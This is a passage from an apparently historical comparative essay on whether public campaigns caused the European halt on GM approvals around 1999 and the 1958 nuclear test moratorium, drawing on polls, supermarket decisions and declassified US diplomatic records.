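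Most of the supermarkets gave in within weeks of the heavy press coverage of February 1999. In March, Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's announced within a day of each other that they would remove GM ingredients from their own brands. Sainsbury's also formed a buying group for GM-free supplies with Marks & Spencer and five chains from other countries, including Carrefour of France and Migros of Switzerland. The Independent's *Tesco isolated over policy on GM foods* reported that Tesco, the market leader, was "now left chasing the field", and printed a table of the top supermarkets' plans with Friends of the Earth's verdicts.

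Tesco changed its policy on 27 April and agreed to work with Greenpeace to find GM-free ingredients (Waugh, 1999, *Tesco and Unilever ban GM products banned*). Unilever, the world's largest food manufacturer and until then a keen supporter of GM food, gave it up the same day. Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes followed within two days. Supermarkets then competed for the credit. In December the Advertising Standards Authority upheld complaints from two rival chains that Sainsbury's had wrongly claimed to be the first major chain to ban GM ingredients.

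Public hostility only partly explains how fast the supermarket chains moved. According to Farmers Weekly's *Food giants join GM ban*, Tesco acted after a survey in which one customer in four wanted GM products off the shelves. The rest had no reason to object to their removal, because GM soya made the food neither better nor noticeably cheaper. Tesco used GM ingredients in only 150 of its 20,000 own-label products, so it could satisfy the worried minority at little cost, and it risked losing some of them to competitors if it refused.

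Ministers were much harder to move than supermarkets, which could change their suppliers without anyone's permission. When four British conservation agencies asked for a moratorium on GM crops in 1998, Jeff Rooker, an agriculture minister, told them that he could do nothing and was not sure "we are in the driving seat" (Monbiot 1998, *Counter Spun*). EU law required the government to accept products that the EU had approved, and Tony Blair's government supported the technology anyway.

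But supermarkets could not stop an approval, and their promises covered less than many shoppers may have assumed. Sainsbury's finished removing GM ingredients from its own-brand products in July 1999 but could not guarantee that its meat came from animals raised without GM feed (Houchin 1999, *Sainsbury brand goes GM-free*). Apart from Iceland's, the major withdrawals came several months after the EU's last approval in October 1998. They cannot have started the gap in approvals, though they may have encouraged ministers to make it official in June 1999.

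### Monsanto's advertising campaign

Monsanto had expected Europeans to accept GM food eventually. Its British spokeswoman told campaigners that people would have its soya "whether they like it or not", according to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*. In June 1998 the company began a £1 million advertising campaign in the British press. The advertisements presented GM food as a subject for public debate and Monsanto's view as one opinion among several.

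Greenberg Research found that the share of Britons who considered GM food unacceptable rose from 38 per cent in October 1997 to 51 per cent in September 1998, according to leaked results reported by BioWorld. The pollsters wrote, "We keep thinking that we have reached the low point."

This does not show that the advertising turned people against GM food. The firm also asked about the term "genetic modification", and 36 per cent viewed it negatively in October 1997, 44 per cent in May 1998 and 50 per cent in September. More than half of the rise came before the campaign began. Opinion worsened a little faster during the campaign, but Prince Charles's article and Pusztai's television appearance came in the same months. The advertisements did not stop the decline, and they may or may not have added to it.

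Monsanto had aimed the campaign at the "upper socio-economic segment" of British society, and it seems to have had some success there, since the same polling found growing support among members of parliament, civil servants and the "socio-economic elite". These would have been the right people to persuade if governments had been about to decide the matter, but in Britain the supermarkets decided it, and they cared about ordinary shoppers. Monsanto had little to offer those shoppers, because a soybean that tolerates weedkiller benefits the farmer and the company that sells the weedkiller. The usual response to safety worries was that regulators had approved the product, which made matters worse.

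The advertisements also gave opponents something to attack. In August 1999 the ASA upheld four complaints against them. Monsanto had claimed 20 years of safety testing but could document only 16. Some of the original advertisements had also falsely implied that Britain had approved its GM potatoes and tomatoes. The ASA rejected most of the other complaints, including those about environmental benefits. Monsanto (1999) apologised and said it had perhaps not allowed enough for "the difference in culture between the UK and the USA". Its president, Hendrik Verfaillie, had already conceded in March that activists had outsmarted the company, according to Farmers Weekly's *Monsanto admits GM promotion failed* (1999).

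### National bans on approved crops

Campaigners did well with governments in some other countries, first in Austria. According to Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German organisation critical of genetic engineering, Austrian organic farmers had rejected genetic engineering in 1995, and the country's largest newspaper, the *Kronen-Zeitung*, took up the cause along with environmental groups. In April 1997 campaigners held a *Volksbegehren*, a formal petition that parliament must debate if enough voters sign. IATP's *In Europe, Consumers Think Twice* reports that the organisers had predicted about 400,000 signatures and got more than 1.2 million, about 15 per cent of the population. The petition was the GM campaign's closest equivalent to the Japanese petition of 1954.

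The petition demanded that Austria allow no food from genetic engineering, no release of GM organisms and no patents on living things. Part of its case was moral. The text in the Austrian Parliament's *Gentechnik-Volksbegehren* rejects patents on life on ethical grounds and says that creating life should be left to nature. No scientific study could refute these moral objections, but they were not grounds for banning a product under EU law. The safeguard clause in Directive 90/220 let a government suspend an approved GMO only if it had reason to think the product endangered health or the environment.

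On 14 February 1997, three weeks after the EU approved an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy (later part of Novartis), Austria banned it under a clause that let member states restrict an approved product on grounds of risk. Luxembourg did the same in March, and Italy also restricted the maize. A British minister told Parliament that the Austrian and Luxembourg bans were illegal unless those countries could produce new evidence of a hazard (Hansard, 1997). The EU's scientific committees found no such evidence, and in September the Commission moved to make all three countries lift their restrictions. Austria considered suing the Commission or ignoring it.

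The Commission needed the support of other member states to overturn the bans. More than 18 months later it still did not have enough, which Emmott noted with approval in *Towards a Meaningful Moratorium on GMOs*. More governments then joined in. In July 1998 the French prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced a two-year halt to market approvals for GM plants, such as oilseed rape, that could cross with other species. In November Greece banned one GM oilseed rape that the EU had approved, and France banned the same one and another.

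The French change was the most important, because France was a large country that had previously sponsored GM crops. It had forwarded two oilseed rape applications to the Commission with favourable opinions in 1995. When the EU approved both in June 1997, France withheld the final consent needed to sell them, according to *EC*, the American submission to the WTO panel. Greenpeace and another campaign group, Ecoropa, also went to court in France and obtained an injunction against further growing of the Novartis maize. Under the ruling, the harvest was locked away.

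By June 1999 four countries had used the safeguard clause six times to impose bans on grounds of risk. The European Commission's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2004) records that its scientific advisers, whose judgement the procedure relied on, found no new evidence to justify any of these bans. The bans survived because other governments, which had their own voters to think about, would not vote to remove them.

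Green parties helped the campaign from within national governments. Italy and Finland had Green environment ministers, and in late 1998 the German Greens entered the federal government and took the environment, health and foreign ministries. Emmott also pointed out that Austria, Germany and Finland would hold the EU's rotating presidency in succession from 1998 to 1999. But Austria and Luxembourg had acted before the German Greens took office, so Green ministers strengthened resistance that had begun without them.

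In December 1999 the EU's senior environment official said that legal action against the national bans was unlikely in the near future, as Mann (1999) reported for Reuters. A government that banned an approved crop without new evidence therefore ran little risk of the EU taking it to court soon.

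## Reading the opinion polls of both controversies

In March 1955, a year after the Bravo test, interviewers from the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) in Chicago asked Americans whether their country "should continue its hydrogen bomb tests, or should we stop them now". Eighty per cent said continue and 15 per cent said stop. The interviewers then asked those who said continue about an agreement between "all countries, including Russia and the United States", to end such tests, and 62 per cent of them called it a good idea.

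Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, combined the two answers. Of the 80 per cent who backed testing, 62 per cent would accept an agreed halt, which is about 50 per cent of the whole sample. Adding the 15 per cent who wanted to stop anyway gives 65 per cent in favour of an agreed halt, with 27 per cent against and 8 per cent undecided. This assumes that the 15 per cent, who were not asked the second question, would also have accepted an agreement, which seems safe. A newspaper could have used the same interviews to report either that four in five Americans backed testing or that two in three wanted it to end.

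### A halt by America alone and a halt by everyone

In April 1957 Gallup asked whether the United States should stop nuclear testing if all other nations, including Russia, agreed to stop, and 64 per cent said it should. A year later Gallup asked only whether the United States should stop, and 28 per cent said yes. Both results appear in *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, a press release from an advocacy group, the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Graham's doctoral thesis, which compares 42 national polls, 18 state polls and one poll of an elite group, finds the same split in American opinion until 1963.

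Some of that drop may reflect a real change in opinion, because the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The NORC interviews are better evidence that the wording mattered, since the same people answered both questions.

| Date | Sample | What interviewers asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | National | Going ahead with the planned H-bomb tests or calling off the rest | 71% go ahead |
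| March 1955 | National | Continuing or stopping American H-bomb tests | 80% continue, 15% stop |
| March 1955 | Same people | An agreement by all countries to stop | 65% for, 27% against (combined) |
| April 1957 | National | Stopping if all other nations agreed to stop | 64% for, 28% against |
| April 1958 | National | The United States stopping | 28% for, 60% against |
| May 1958 | Minnesota | Holding or cancelling that year's Pacific tests | 62% hold, 24% cancel |
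| March 1960 | Minnesota | Starting tests again that year | 28% good idea, 51% poor idea |
| September 1961 | Minnesota | The American return to testing after the Soviet one | 89% approve |

Readers can easily confuse support for a test ban with support for a halt by their own country. In 1957 and 1958, 63 per cent of Americans supported a test ban, which Wittner cites as a sign of strong opposition to nuclear testing, but in April 1958, 60 per cent did not want the United States to stop its own tests.

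Support for an agreement averaged 67 per cent across the polls that Graham collected. The average rises to 73 per cent without three awkward questions. One of these presented the test ban as a Russian proposal, which probably put some people off.

Americans also doubted that any agreement would work. In April 1957, 87 per cent of Minnesotans said they could not count on Russia to halt its tests if the United States did. In September 1958, just before the Geneva talks, 67 per cent expected the three powers to fail to agree. Many people who told pollsters they favoured an agreement must have doubted they would see one, so their answers are weaker evidence of how they would have judged a real agreement amid arguments about cheating.

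The political scientist Eugene Rosi, who studied the polls of 1954 to 1958, thought public opinion on testing was volatile. Graham disagrees, saying the swings mostly disappear once the two kinds of question are separated. He is right about the biggest swings, but even within each group, results typically varied by more than ten points around the average. His averages also mix state and national polls. For both reasons, the direction of each majority is much more certain than its size.

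### Fear of fallout and strength of feeling

In March 1955, only 17 per cent of Americans could explain what "fallout" meant. By November 1961, 56 per cent could, and Graham knows of no larger rise in public knowledge on any nuclear issue. In April 1957, 52 per cent thought that fallout from the tests then under way was a real danger.

But this had little effect on support for testing. In 1961, 61 per cent still thought there was not then enough fallout in the air to endanger people, so the harm seemed to lie in the future. In polls from 1958 to 1963, only about 10 to 20 per cent of the public gave fallout as their reason for wanting to stop tests or supporting a ban. Others worried about fallout but worried more about falling behind the Soviet Union, or believed the claim that further tests would produce a cleaner bomb.

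Graham concludes that campaigners chose the wrong argument. He says they hid the large majority that already favoured an agreement with the Soviet Union by stressing fallout and an immediate halt. This criticism fits Adlai Stevenson's 1956 campaign fairly well, but not the whole movement. Linus Pauling's 1957 petition, for instance, asked for an international agreement.

How much people appeared to care depended heavily on how pollsters asked. When NORC offered a list of foreign policy topics in March 1955, 46 per cent said they took a great deal of interest in the hydrogen bomb tests, more than said so about the United Nations or German rearmament. When Gallup asked people in 1959 to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list, between 1 and 3 per cent named nuclear testing. The open question can understate concern, because a person can name only one problem and may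 also care about others. Still, it suggests that few Americans had testing at the front of their minds, even though most would give an opinion if asked.

The polls are even less direct evidence of how people voted. Late in the 1956 presidential campaign, 17 per cent of Minnesotans said that the H-bomb tests were a major election issue for them personally. Graham argues that the issue hurt Stevenson because voters thought he was calling for America to stop testing alone, and rejected the idea. He points out that the main academic survey of that election did not ask about the test ban, so it could not have detected such an effect. His evidence is that opinion on testing split sharply along party lines during the campaign and for about six months afterwards, but hardly did so at other times. That split could also have arisen because people who already preferred Eisenhower or Stevenson adopted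 their candidate's view on testing.

### Opinion outside the United States

Polls from other countries in 1957 and 1958 seem to show more opposition to testing, though again the questions differed. According to Wittner, 89 per cent of Japanese supported a worldwide ban on testing and making nuclear weapons, and 76 per cent of Britons backed an agreement to end tests. In New Delhi, 90 per cent thought the United States should stop testing by itself. Only the New Delhi result concerns a one-sided halt, and it comes from a single city in a country that had no bomb and would have given up nothing if American tests ended.

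In late 1957 pollsters also asked people in eight countries whether H-bomb tests would harm future generations. A majority in every country said they would, from 55 per cent in Brazil to 76 per cent in Norway. In France the figure was 73 per cent, and the French government exploded its first nuclear bomb a little over two years later. People could believe that tests were harmful without opposing a French bomb, and the government did not need their approval to test one.

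Officials in Washington often judged foreign opinion from newspapers and diplomats rather than polls. *Memorandum From the Director of the United States Information Agency (Murrow)*, sent to President Kennedy in September 1961, reported comment from non-aligned countries that criticised the Soviet return to testing and added that an American one would be "a very bad thing" too. This was useful to a president deciding when to resume testing, but it came from people who wrote or spoke in public, who may not have been typical.

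### What Europeans told the Eurobarometer about GM food

The EU's regular opinion survey, the Eurobarometer, covered biotechnology in late 1996 and late 1999, with about 1,000 interviews in most member states. Between the two surveys, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. It rose in nearly every other member state, usually by ten points or more.

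Interviewers described the use of modern biotechnology in making food, for example to add protein, make it keep longer or change its taste. They asked whether people agreed that this was useful, risky, morally acceptable and something to encourage, and analysts worked out support and opposition from the answers. Interviewers did not ask whether the EU should stop approving GM products.

The example favoured the industry. The imported soya had none of these advantages, so a question about it might have found even more opposition. But the percentages leave out people who had no clear view. If a quarter of French respondents were undecided, for example, 65 per cent of the rest would be only about 49 per cent of all respondents. The figure therefore does not represent two-thirds of the French population, still less two-thirds support for a moratorium.

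Europeans did not reject all genetic engineering. They supported its medical uses much more strongly than GM food and judged insect-resistant crops less harshly, but the EU halt covered both crops and food.

As with nuclear testing, many people held an opinion without feeling strongly about it. By the end of 1999, about half of the Britons who had a view on GM food opposed it, but in the survey that Tesco relied on in spring 1999, only one customer in four wanted it off the shelves. The two surveys had different samples and questions, so the gap is only a rough guide to how strongly people felt. The Austrian petition of 1997 is a better sign of strong feeling, because more than a million people made the effort to sign it.

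### Whether opinion moved before policy

Most Americans favoured an agreed halt by early 1955. Eisenhower's government first made a conditional offer to suspend tests in 1957, and it stopped testing in late 1958. Public opinion had barely changed in the meantime, so it cannot explain why the government acted in 1958 and not three years earlier. At most, majority support made the step safer to take once something else had changed, such as the Soviet announcement of a halt or the prospect of detecting secret tests.

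On the narrower question of stopping American tests, the government acted before it had majority support. Eisenhower offered a halt only four months after Gallup found 60 per cent against stopping. By March 1960, well into the moratorium, 51 per cent of Minnesotans thought resuming tests would be a poor idea. People may have got used to the halt, or judged it differently now that the Soviet Union was also observing it.

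Public support for the test halt seems to have faded quickly. Graham reports that from January 1961 most respondents, first in Minnesota and then nationally, wanted to resume testing. But pollsters had also changed their question. In 1960 the Minnesota interviewers asked only whether new tests were a good idea. In 1961 they first reminded people that the United States had stopped testing in the hope of a treaty and that no treaty had been signed. The reminder could have led people to conclude that the halt had failed, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift was real.

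Before the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, most Americans already wanted the United States to resume, but Kennedy waited. In November 1961 more Americans opposed than supported a return to atmospheric tests, but by March 1962 at least 60 per cent supported it. Burr and Montford date the American return to atmospheric tests to that spring. Soviet tests had put pressure on both the public and the president, so the close timing does not show that either followed the other.

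The evidence that people followed their leaders is better for college-educated Americans. They were less favourable to a test ban than other Americans in 1955 and 1956, but became more favourable than others after Eisenhower began to speak in favour of one in 1957. The wider public had supported an agreement before Eisenhower did, so Graham rejects the idea that approval spread downwards from the educated.

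Support for the 1963 treaty was less overwhelming than its supporters later made it look. The Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers reports that 61 per cent of Americans wanted the Senate to approve it. Graham gives 63 per cent for what appears to be the same Gallup poll, but notes that interviewers asked only the 77 per cent who had heard of the treaty, so about half of all adults had heard of it and wanted it approved. Still, only 17 per cent of those asked were against it, and senators had more reason to fear determined opponents than people who had not heard of the treaty.

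The two Eurobarometer surveys cannot show whether opposition to GM food rose before the halt, after it or both, because the last approval and the ministers' declarations all fell between them. Monsanto's British polls help a little, because they had already recorded a steep rise in hostility by September 1998, just before the last approval.

The 1996 survey also took place about seven months after the BSE announcement, so its lower figures already include any immediate effect of BSE. The alarm of March 1996 cannot by itself explain the later rise, though the distrust it left behind may have contributed.

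Opinion and policy diverged after that. Opposition eased in several countries by the next survey, in 2002, while the halt continued. In late 2005, more than a year after approvals had resumed, most Europeans who had an opinion still did not want GM food encouraged.

### Whether either halt needed a majority

Graham proposes a scale for how much public opinion matters in arms control. A popular president can defy a majority of 50 to 59 per cent, though doing so gives his opponents an opening. A majority of 60 to 69 per cent influences policy even when powerful officials oppose it, one of 70 to 79 per cent largely decides the matter, and one above 80 per cent overcomes opposition.

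The moratorium does not fit this scale well. In April 1958 opposition to an American halt stood at 60 per cent, and Eisenhower went ahead that autumn. Graham treats his decision as a step against public opinion that later became hard to defend. But Eisenhower offered to stop only if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, so the halt also resembled the arrangement that 64 per cent had supported in 1957. It had no signed agreement or inspection, though, and pollsters had not clearly asked Americans about a reciprocal halt on those terms before he chose it. The two polls suggest different answers about whether he had majority support, and neither question closely matched the halt he chose.

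The Soviet government had stopped testing first, and in a country with no independent polls or contested elections, it did not need majority support to do so.

Polls are also poor evidence of whether campaigns caused anything. They measure opinion, but opinion can influence a decision only if the people deciding know of it or fear it. Graham found that neither Kennedy's pollster nor his security staff understood how strongly the public backed an agreement with the Soviet Union until after Kennedy had settled on a limited treaty. Nor can polls show what Americans would have thought without SANE and Pauling. They do count against the idea that the campaigners succeeded by teaching Americans to fear fallout and so turning them against testing, because Americans learned about fallout but mostly went on supporting tests. If the campaigners helped to bring about the halt, they probably did so through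 opinion abroad, a committed minority at home or the arguments they gave to officials who already wanted to stop.

A minority of governments could block a decision in the Council, so the GM halt did not depend on a majority across Europe. Opposition was high in most of the five countries whose ministers declared the suspension. Hostile opinion was not enough by itself, since opposition in Britain rose about as much as in France and the British government did not change course. French and Greek opinion affected what companies could sell in Britain because French and Greek ministers were willing to act on it.

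## Getting three nuclear powers to stop testing in 1958

On 24 March 1958 Eisenhower and his senior advisers considered announcing a test halt before the Soviet Union could. American intelligence thought the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, might announce one within two or three days. According to his *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, Dulles wanted Eisenhower to say that he planned no more tests for two years after the American series about to begin in the Pacific. Dulles warned that if Khrushchev spoke first, world opinion would turn against the United States, which needed international support for more than winning a war.

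Strauss, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles and General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, strongly opposed the plan. Twining thought allies might conclude that America was frightened. Eisenhower asked whether he could present the halt as a routine administrative decision, but his advisers saw difficulties in that too, and they dropped the idea. Dulles had also begun to worry about embarrassing the British and West German leaders, who had received no warning.

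The draft announcement Dulles brought to the meeting denied that fallout from tests was dangerous. He wanted to stop testing because foreigners objected to it, though he did not accept their main objection.

### The Soviet halt of 31 March

The Soviet announcement came a week later. On 4 April Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower and called on the United States and Britain to give up testing as well.

Moscow gave up little at first by halting its tests. The Soviet Union had just finished a series that Eisenhower's reply described as "of unprecedented intensity", and it had kept the option to resume. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, complained that Moscow had promised in "bold headlines" not to test again, then added in "small type" that it might resume if the Americans went ahead with their Pacific series.

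The other two governments had much more to give up. The Americans had announced their Hardtack series long before and were ready to begin, and Britain still needed tests to make its weapons lighter. Agreeing to stop would mean cancelling work that the Soviet Union had already done, but if they refused, they would be the only countries adding new fallout to the air, and Khrushchev could criticize them for every explosion.

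A long halt would have hurt Moscow more, because American scientists believed their country was ahead in most types of weapon. State Department officials thought the Soviet government might still consider it worthwhile. In a letter that Burr and Montford summarise, three of them suggested that a test ban would keep other countries from getting the bomb with fairly little sacrifice, and would help Moscow resist Chinese requests for nuclear weapons. The officials were making an informed guess, since they had no access to Soviet deliberations.

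According to Papers Past's *Press Views On A-Test Ban*, a New Zealand newspaper report of 2 April, American newspapers were still complaining that Washington had given the Soviet Union a "devastating propaganda lead". Dulles then told reporters about the White House meeting and said the government had decided not to adopt a plan "merely for propaganda purposes". The Press' *Nuclear Test Ban* (1958) reported that Senator Hubert Humphrey, a Democrat who led the Senate's work on disarmament, accused Dulles of having advised Eisenhower to reject a halt. Dulles had in fact proposed the halt, though he may have wavered afterwards. *Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster*, a note by Eisenhower's staff secretary, records that Strauss telephoned the White House on 25 March to say that Dulles had come round to his view.

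### The agreement to hold a technical conference

Eisenhower replied to Khrushchev on 8 April. He offered to study with the Soviet Union how inspectors could check that tests had ended, but he did not agree to stop testing. The day before, his press secretary, James Hagerty, had suggested a high-level UN conference to end both nuclear tests and the production of material for weapons. Eisenhower thought this might "make Khrushchev squirm", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, but he left it out of his letter.

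The narrower offer raised a difficulty because American policy still tied a test halt to an end to making nuclear material for weapons (the cut-off). A State Department plan published by the Office of the Historian proposed a three-year suspension, after which tests would resume if the powers had not agreed on a cut-off. After the letter to Khrushchev, Eisenhower and Dulles discussed whether they were now willing to study inspection for a test halt alone. Eisenhower said the matter was "not an easy one", but both men thought that control in any field would be progress.

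Khrushchev accepted, and scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer for the Conference of Experts. Eisenhower could agree to the conference without conceding that tests should stop. He had long insisted on inspection, and the meeting would show whether Soviet scientists would accept that inspection could work.

Eisenhower was also getting different scientific advice. After Sputnik he had appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser and had given more standing to a committee of outside scientists. A government study led by the physicist Hans Bethe reported on 27 March that by the end of the year the United States should be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes of weapon. It also concluded that monitoring stations, inspections and flights over Soviet territory could together enforce a ban, though small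 underground tests would be hard to detect. Strauss had argued that America had to keep testing to stay ahead, but if the study was right, stopping would preserve the lead.

By the end of April Dulles was pressing for a halt again. In a memorandum to Eisenhower (State Department, 1958), he reported that four outside advisers, two of them generals, agreed with him. He wrote that further tests would bring slight military gains and might end in "the moral isolation of the United States". Killian had made a persuasive case that more testing would help the Soviet programme more than the American one. Dulles also pointed out that as long as the United States defended its tests, other countries would not press Moscow to accept American proposals for inspection and a cut-off.

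The advisers wanted Eisenhower to offer a test halt "at a time of our own choosing" rather than save it for a summit meeting, where it would look like a Soviet victory. Dulles admitted that Strauss and Quarles might not wholly agree.

In June Strauss brought Dulles a plan for underground tests in Nevada that autumn. Dulles approved it but said he still wanted to be able to suspend testing once the Pacific series was over (*Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss*, 1958). By 10 July, about six weeks before the experts reported, Eisenhower was already preparing for a halt. He told Dulles that day that they would probably have to take a political decision soon, and that the AEC should therefore add any tests it really needed to the current series (Joseph Greene, *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*, 1958).

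### The experts' report and the AEC's alternative

The experts finished on 21 August and concluded that a network of about 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. A kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. They did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

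Eisenhower benefited most from the Soviet scientists' agreement that a control system was technically possible. He could now present a halt as the next step after the Soviets had accepted something he had asked for, rather than as a reply to Khrushchev's challenge in March.

The AEC was trying to avoid a complete halt. John McCone, who had replaced Strauss as its chairman that summer, proposed that the powers either test underground without limit or keep testing above ground, with American and Soviet tests each limited to a fixed amount of fallout a year. The idea had come from Willard Libby and Edward Teller. According to a staff paper enclosed with *Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter*, they feared that the United States would otherwise be "forced by public opinion into a complete test cessation".

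The State Department paper acknowledged that either plan would have met much of the complaint about fallout, but found both politically inadequate. The United States had already proposed suspending tests, so an offer only to limit them would look like a retreat. The Soviet Union would refuse, and could go on using the issue in its propaganda. Continued testing would also do nothing to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and would let the Soviet Union catch up.

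In early August, before the experts had finished, Dulles and McCone debated a test halt with officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and the White House. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that McCone wanted to test anti-missile warheads, the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, which had reached only part of its intended power, and smaller, low-fallout bombs for battlefield use. Quarles agreed that stopping would hurt the United States militarily. The Joint Chiefs also gave a negative opinion that month, according to the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

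But Quarles no longer thought the government was free to refuse. He called McCone's plan rational but said the United States had abandoned that course "when we embarked on the Geneva exercise". By discussing how to verify a halt, it had implied that it would accept one if both sides could agree on inspection. Killian, who had also favoured the AEC's view at first, now said the problem was no longer radiation but the Geneva discussions. McCone persuaded neither man with his objection, formally correct, that taking part in the talks had committed nobody to a change of policy.

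Dulles said he regretted giving up tests and had liked McCone's idea at first. But he thought the governments of Japan and India could no longer support the American position, and neither could the governments likely to take power in Britain and West Germany. He told the meeting that being "isolated, encircled and strangled" was a greater danger than a massive atomic attack, provided the United States could still retaliate. Philip Farley, his adviser on atomic energy, added that if the United States waited, Soviet propaganda would make any later offer look like the result of Soviet pressure.

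Quarles asked for one large exception that would let both sides carry out tests too small for the control system to detect reliably. He assumed the Soviet Union would carry them out anyway. The State Department reserved its position, and Eisenhower's eventual offer covered all weapons tests.

On 20 August Strauss made a last appeal to Eisenhower, at the urging of Teller and McCone. By his own account, Strauss saw the decision as a triumph for the Russians and the Democrats. According to his note, Eisenhower replied that the AEC's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future". Strauss disliked the decision and had no reason to improve the president's argument, so the note is good evidence that Eisenhower wanted more than a propaganda success.

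### Persuading Macmillan

Britain was hard to persuade because Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had a weapons programme to protect and the country was about to begin another series of tests. In *Message From Macmillan to Eisenhower*, he said he could agree to a suspension "with a clear conscience" if the United States gave Britain the information that the British tests would have provided. He also thought a suspension "really means abandonment".

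Congress had made this exchange possible in July by amending the law on atomic secrets. Dulles told Macmillan that Washington had delayed its decision for several months, largely to avoid confronting Britain with a halt before the United States could share this knowledge. Eisenhower now promised to be generous in sharing it.

In a separate message, Macmillan argued that the experts had shown only that control was possible in theory. If the West stopped testing at once, Moscow would have what it wanted "without having to pay any price for it" and could then refuse real inspection. He proposed stopping only explosions above about 25 kilotons, which national systems could already detect. This would also answer much of the public criticism on health grounds. He worried about offending the French prime minister, Charles de Gaulle, whose country was preparing its first test, and wanted to wait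 until the UN General Assembly opened in September. The British tests would last until at least mid-October anyway.

In *Telegram Dulte 2 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*, Dulles replied that a delay would look as if the two governments had "surrendered to Soviet pressures". He did not share Macmillan's fear that the West could never resume testing. If the announcement linked the suspension to progress on disarmament, he argued, the Russians would take the blame for a lack of progress. To keep the option of resuming, he also refused to describe the halt as a health measure. If the government admitted that tests were harmful, he wrote, "we might have burned our bridges behind us". He gave way on the date, agreeing to begin on 31 October, after the British tests.

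Macmillan then accepted that Eisenhower needed to act quickly "to recover the initiative with world opinion". Macmillan himself seems to have felt less of that pressure. In *Message From Macmillan to John Foster Dulles*, he explained that he had been thinking less about world opinion, "which I know is not fully with us on this issue", than about getting international controls onto Soviet territory.

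### The offer of 22 August and the last tests

Eisenhower and his staff also had to decide how long the halt should last. Christian Herter, Dulles's deputy, suggested only nine months, but recognized that the Americans would then seem to be stopping "simply until we were ready to start another test series", according to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. Herter also warned that if they waited a week for the experts' report to become public, a Soviet propaganda campaign might spoil the effect. Scientists objected that the Soviet Union could cheat if peaceful explosions, such as those for excavation, continued during the talks.

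The White House's *Statement by the President* (1958) promptly welcomed the experts' conclusions and offered to negotiate a suspension of tests with a control system. If the other nuclear powers agreed in principle, the United States would stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". It would then renew the suspension a year at a time, but only if inspection was working and the powers were making progress on other arms control. Macmillan's government made a parallel announcement.

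For years Washington had insisted that an inspection system be in place before testing stopped. Under the offer, it would accept a year-long halt without inspection in order to negotiate such a system, which was the risk Macmillan had seen.

By the end of August the Soviet government had said it was willing to talk, and Eisenhower welcomed the news (The Press, *Eisenhower Pleased*, 1958). The United States and Britain still planned more tests before 31 October. In *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (McCone)*, McCone (1958) asked for another series in Nevada, and Eisenhower approved it on 29 August, a week after his offer. Teller's laboratory wanted to test several small weapons before the deadline.

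The Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn, ending the unilateral halt that had caused Washington so much trouble. Two days later it accepted the date of 31 October, according to a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, but asked for foreign ministers to attend instead of disarmament specialists. Western observers saw this as a way to exploit the ministers' busy schedules. Dulles told an American delegate on 28 October that the Soviets seemed to be taking "a new look at their position", as the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1958) records. He feared that this would make the talks more difficult.

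When the conference opened, the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, proposed an agreement to stop tests forever, which the Americans would not accept without inspection. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop* called his proposal unacceptable. The Soviet government also continued to address a wider audience. On the opening day it sent the UN a statement on ending tests and asked for it to be circulated as an official document, according to Sobolev's *Letter dated 31 October 1958 from the Permanent Representative* (1958).

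The Soviet Union kept testing in the first days of November 1958, after American and British tests had stopped. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* of 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) reminded the public that his offer to suspend testing had depended on the Soviet Union not testing. He said the United States was no longer obliged to refrain from testing but would do so for the time being, and would reconsider if the Soviet tests did not stop soon.

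Eisenhower had good reason to be patient. The American series was complete, so a few weeks' delay did the military little harm, and for once the Soviet Union was the only country testing. If he had resumed tests at once, he would have given up that advantage within days of the talks opening. The Soviet Union held no further tests, so all three powers were now observing the halt. In Geneva the delegates argued about the agenda for three weeks and then went ahead without one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Progress Slight at Geneva* (1958).

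### Whether the protests caused the halt

Historians disagree about how much credit campaigners deserve for the halt. Lawrence Wittner gives much of it to the movement against the bomb and the public opinion it aroused. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), emphasises contacts between Soviet and Western scientists, which he argues helped the case for a halt reach the Soviet leadership.

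Other historians emphasise the role of governments more. Robert Divine's *Blowing on the Wind* (1978) follows the public debate over fallout closely but also stresses the strategic and diplomatic calculations in Washington. In a 2007 book on the scientific advice Eisenhower received, Benjamin Greene argues that the president had long been interested in a ban and could act once he heard from scientists other than Strauss's allies. Martha Smith-Norris is more sceptical of Eisenhower's commitment and pays more attention to relations with Britain.

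The declassified records support Wittner on one important point. In private, in March, April and August, Dulles gave fear of hostile opinion abroad as his main reason for stopping tests. Teller and Libby, who wanted to go on testing, also expected public opinion to force a halt. Dulles may have exaggerated the danger to win over his colleagues, but he had no obvious ulterior motive for wanting a halt, and he told them he would have liked tests to continue.

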